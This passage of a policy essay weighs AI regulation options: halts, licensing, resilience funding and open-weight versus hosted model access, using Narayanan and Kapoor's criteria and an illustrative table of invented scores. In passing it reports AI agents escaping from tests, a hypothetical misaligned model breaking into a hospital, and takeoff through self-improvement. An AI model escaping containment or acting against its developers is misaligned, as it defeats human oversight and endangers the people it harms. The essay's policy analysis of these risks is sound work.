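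MIRI's argument does succeed against anyone who thinks the common measures are enough, because audits and better-defended hospitals will not save us if superintelligence is close and nobody can align it. But this is a reason to add to those measures rather than drop them, and a halt would depend on some of the same work. For example, Barnett and Scher want better forecasts of AI capabilities and a plan for AI emergencies, which they consider useful in most of their scenarios. A government would also be much better able to enforce a halt if it already had trained inspectors and knew where its large data centres were.

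### What may a state forbid?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to bans and licences whether or not the measures would work. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A taxpayer who considers research into defences pointless loses a little money when the government funds it, whereas a developer without a required licence is forbidden to build a model that many informed people consider harmless. They add that it is unclear how to quantify a violation of this principle, so a table of costs and benefits will tend to leave it out.

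Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

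An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. It is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative could address the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests before release fairly mild and call export controls on chips modest.

Kapoor and Narayanan support their caution with history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted encryption software, on the grounds that criminals would use it to hide, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and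 online banking and shopping now rely on encryption. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans accepted a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. They fear that AI would lead to more such expansions, since each new digital technology could justify further controls.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their view of the economy but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls their original essay one of the wisest about AI and then asks what happens if it is wrong. He observes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. An AI system that improved itself could very quickly acquire dangerous abilities across many fields. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

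In Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because some of its abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justifies rules to keep dangerous products off the market. If Thompson is right about the surprises, waiting for demonstrated harm means that somebody will be hurt before the rules are made. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson never specifies which restrictions would be acceptable, and that resilience protects people whether or not anyone predicted the danger. Backup generators do offer that kind of protection, but vaccines and software repairs offer much less of it, because somebody has to design them for a particular threat.

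The three marks also give different results for misuse and misalignment. If a criminal misuses a model, a ban on releasing it burdens a company that did not commit the crime. But if a model breaks into a hospital because its developer failed to align or contain it, the developer is much more directly responsible. The Sanders–Casar bill is precautionary, but it would go through Congress in the usual way, so it lacks the third mark. And if no amount of resilience would stop a superintelligence, there is no milder alternative to restriction. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, a law against uncontrollable systems may therefore be easier to justify than a law against tools that criminals could use, provided its supporters can show the danger is real.

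### Does inaction need a justification too?

Someone who lives near a data centre and owns no shares in an AI company never agreed to the risks of what the company trains there. Sanders makes this point in political terms, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a state should not act on controversial beliefs, such as the belief that a grave risk exists. But the belief that there is no grave risk is also controversial, and if the state may not act on either, the outcome depends on whoever builds the system first.

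The two cases differ somewhat, because a state that bans something uses force, while a state that permits it only fails to prevent a possible harm. There is a good reason to be stricter about force. Somebody among the world's eight billion people fears almost every new technology, and if each of them could demand a ban, hardly anyone could build anything new. Still, governments regularly restrict people who expose others to danger. Before a company can open a nuclear power station, it has to convince a regulator as well as its own engineers that the station is safe, and few people consider this illegitimate.

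The comparison with radiation suggests that inaction needs some justification, and that the evidence required for a rule should depend on how much the rule takes away and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. It doesn't justify a permanent ban on AI research, because radiation is much better understood than superintelligence. After the breaches of 2026, hardly anyone can reasonably deny that AI agents sometimes escape from tests. That fact alone is enough to justify making developers isolate such tests from the internet, which puts little burden on them. Justifying a ban lasting decades requires many further beliefs about what future systems will try to do and whether anyone could stop them, and reasonable people still reject several of those beliefs. But a hospital can defend itself against criminals if someone helps pay for it, while nobody can buy protection from a superintelligence,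 so the case for restriction is stronger if a takeoff is likely.

### Agreed and unfunded

Resilience avoids most of these objections, but only if governments pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American record has been "underwhelming". When they wrote in 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps supported, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They could point only to a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks. The White House has since announced a testing framework and an accord with AI companies, but both are voluntary.

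Their explanation is that resilience requires many people to act together. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate and build early warning systems, and somebody has to get the information to every school and hospital that needs it. This is slow because American government has, over several decades, accumulated procedures and officials that can block a decision. Restricting AI companies looks easier. A president can do some of it alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act. The burden also falls mainly on the companies that create the risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede is morally satisfying.

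Some policies are less likely to be carried out than others, which weakens the case for ranking them only by their effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital security programme is worth 3 points in every scenario but has a one-in-five chance of being funded. Its expected value is 0.6 points, so an executive order that is worth 1 point and will almost certainly take effect is a better use of an official's time. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the normal policymaking process, since the country will need it for later technologies too. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it may take too long to help with AI.

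Their explanation also covers only restrictions that a president can impose. The Sanders–Casar ban would have to pass Congress, which Fortune notes has struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, according to Common Dreams, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. If Congress struggles to pass even a bill that mild, the reach of the proposals is not the only obstacle.

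### Stepping stones or substitutes?

Modest measures might make stronger ones possible later, or they might lead people to believe that the problem has been solved. Recent episodes support each possibility, but none is conclusive.

The clearest sign that a weaker policy can be a stepping stone to a stronger one is Casar's demand to ban recursive self-improvement, which came one day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The audit was not binding, but it gave a legislator a reason to renew his call for binding rules. However, Casar had already proposed the wider ban two months earlier, so METR's findings may have affected the timing of his demand more than his opinion. California also stayed interested in AI after passing SB 53. A year later, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. But a great deal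 had happened in between. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), Thompson describes how dozens of politicians called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety fears. Shocks like this may increase political pressure more than any earlier law does.

Voluntary promises are the most plausible example of a policy that substitutes for legislation. For years AI companies could point to their commitments to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Bernie Sanders' Senate office says that none of them took meaningful steps to keep these promises, so it evidently doesn't count OpenAI's partial pause in August as a meaningful step. If legislators held back because they trusted the promises, the promises did harm in any scenario where a law was needed, though Congress might have done nothing anyway.

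A measure's strictness probably matters less than what it leaves for later policies to build on. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The programme would employ evaluators, whom a later licensing system would need. A page of voluntary guidelines leaves much less to build on.

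Relieving the pressure for stronger measures isn't always bad. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments don't invest in resilience now, events will force them into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. They want modest measures to make drastic ones unnecessary. That would be a success if AI develops as they expect, but in MIRI's scenario the last years in which a halt was possible would pass without one.

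### Combining common measures with bets

A government could adopt the common measures and add a few others that would help if particular scenarios occur. Kapoor and colleagues favour such a "broad portfolio of defenses". Narayanan and Kapoor reject compromises such as licensing ten developers instead of three. A portfolio differs from such a compromise because each measure in it can fully serve its own purpose.

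But policies don't behave like shares. An investor who buys shares in two companies doesn't usually change what either is worth, while one policy can destroy the value of another. If *x* and *y* are two policies, their combined effect in scenario *s* is

*D*(*x* + *y*, *s*) = *D*(*x*, *s*) + *D*(*y*, *s*) + *I*(*x*, *y*, *s*),

where *I* is the interaction between them. It is zero if they don't affect each other and negative if they get in each other's way.

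Suppose a government wants to keep the ability to halt AI and also wants defenders to have capable models. It can support open-weight release, or it can pay for "hosted" access, in which defenders use a model on its developer's servers. The numbers below are invented, except those for the common measures, which come from the earlier worked example.

| Policy | Widespread misuse | Misaligned takeoff | Slow progress |
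|---|---|---|---|
| Common measures | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Ability to halt | −1 | +6 | −1 |
| Open-weight release | +5 | −4 | +2 |
| Hosted access for defenders | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| Common measures, halt and open release, without interaction | +7 | +5 | +2 |
| Common measures, halt and open release, with interaction | +7 | −1 | +2 |
| Common measures, halt and hosted access | +6 | +8 | +1 |

In a takeoff, the portfolio with open release would leave the government slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. A halt can't reach copies of a model on thousands of private machines, so the ability to halt loses its entire value of 6 points. If the policies' effects simply added up, the portfolio would do well in every scenario. Barnett and Scher describe the same conflict. They warn that proliferation makes a coordinated pause harder because it increases the number of people who can develop frontier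 AI.

Hosted access avoids most of this conflict, because the developer can switch the model off. It lowers the government's score by 1 point under misuse and 1 point under slow progress, but raises it by 9 in a takeoff. It also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Defenders would lose their AI during a halt, perhaps when they needed it most, so they would need other protection in reserve. They would also depend on a few companies, which is a serious weakness if the threat comes from those companies or their government.

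Security and deterrence can also work against each other. If great powers prevent a race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, each must be able to monitor and reach the other's projects. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. A company that achieved Security Level 5, which is meant to keep out the most capable states, would protect its weights but undermine the deterrent.

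Other policies achieve more together than they would separately. A short delay before a model's release and a fund for hospital repairs may each achieve little alone, but the delay gives the hospitals time to use the money. Kapoor and Narayanan accept tests before release partly because the tests could give defenders time to prepare.

The order of the bets matters as well. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments that support open release to stay ready to change course, but nobody can withdraw a model that is already public. A government that wants to be able to change course could start with hosted access, which it can withdraw within a day, and delay open release of the most capable models until it knows more about their risks. But a government can't protect the ability to halt on its own. If foreign developers publish equally capable models, that bet will fail unless their governments join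 an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.
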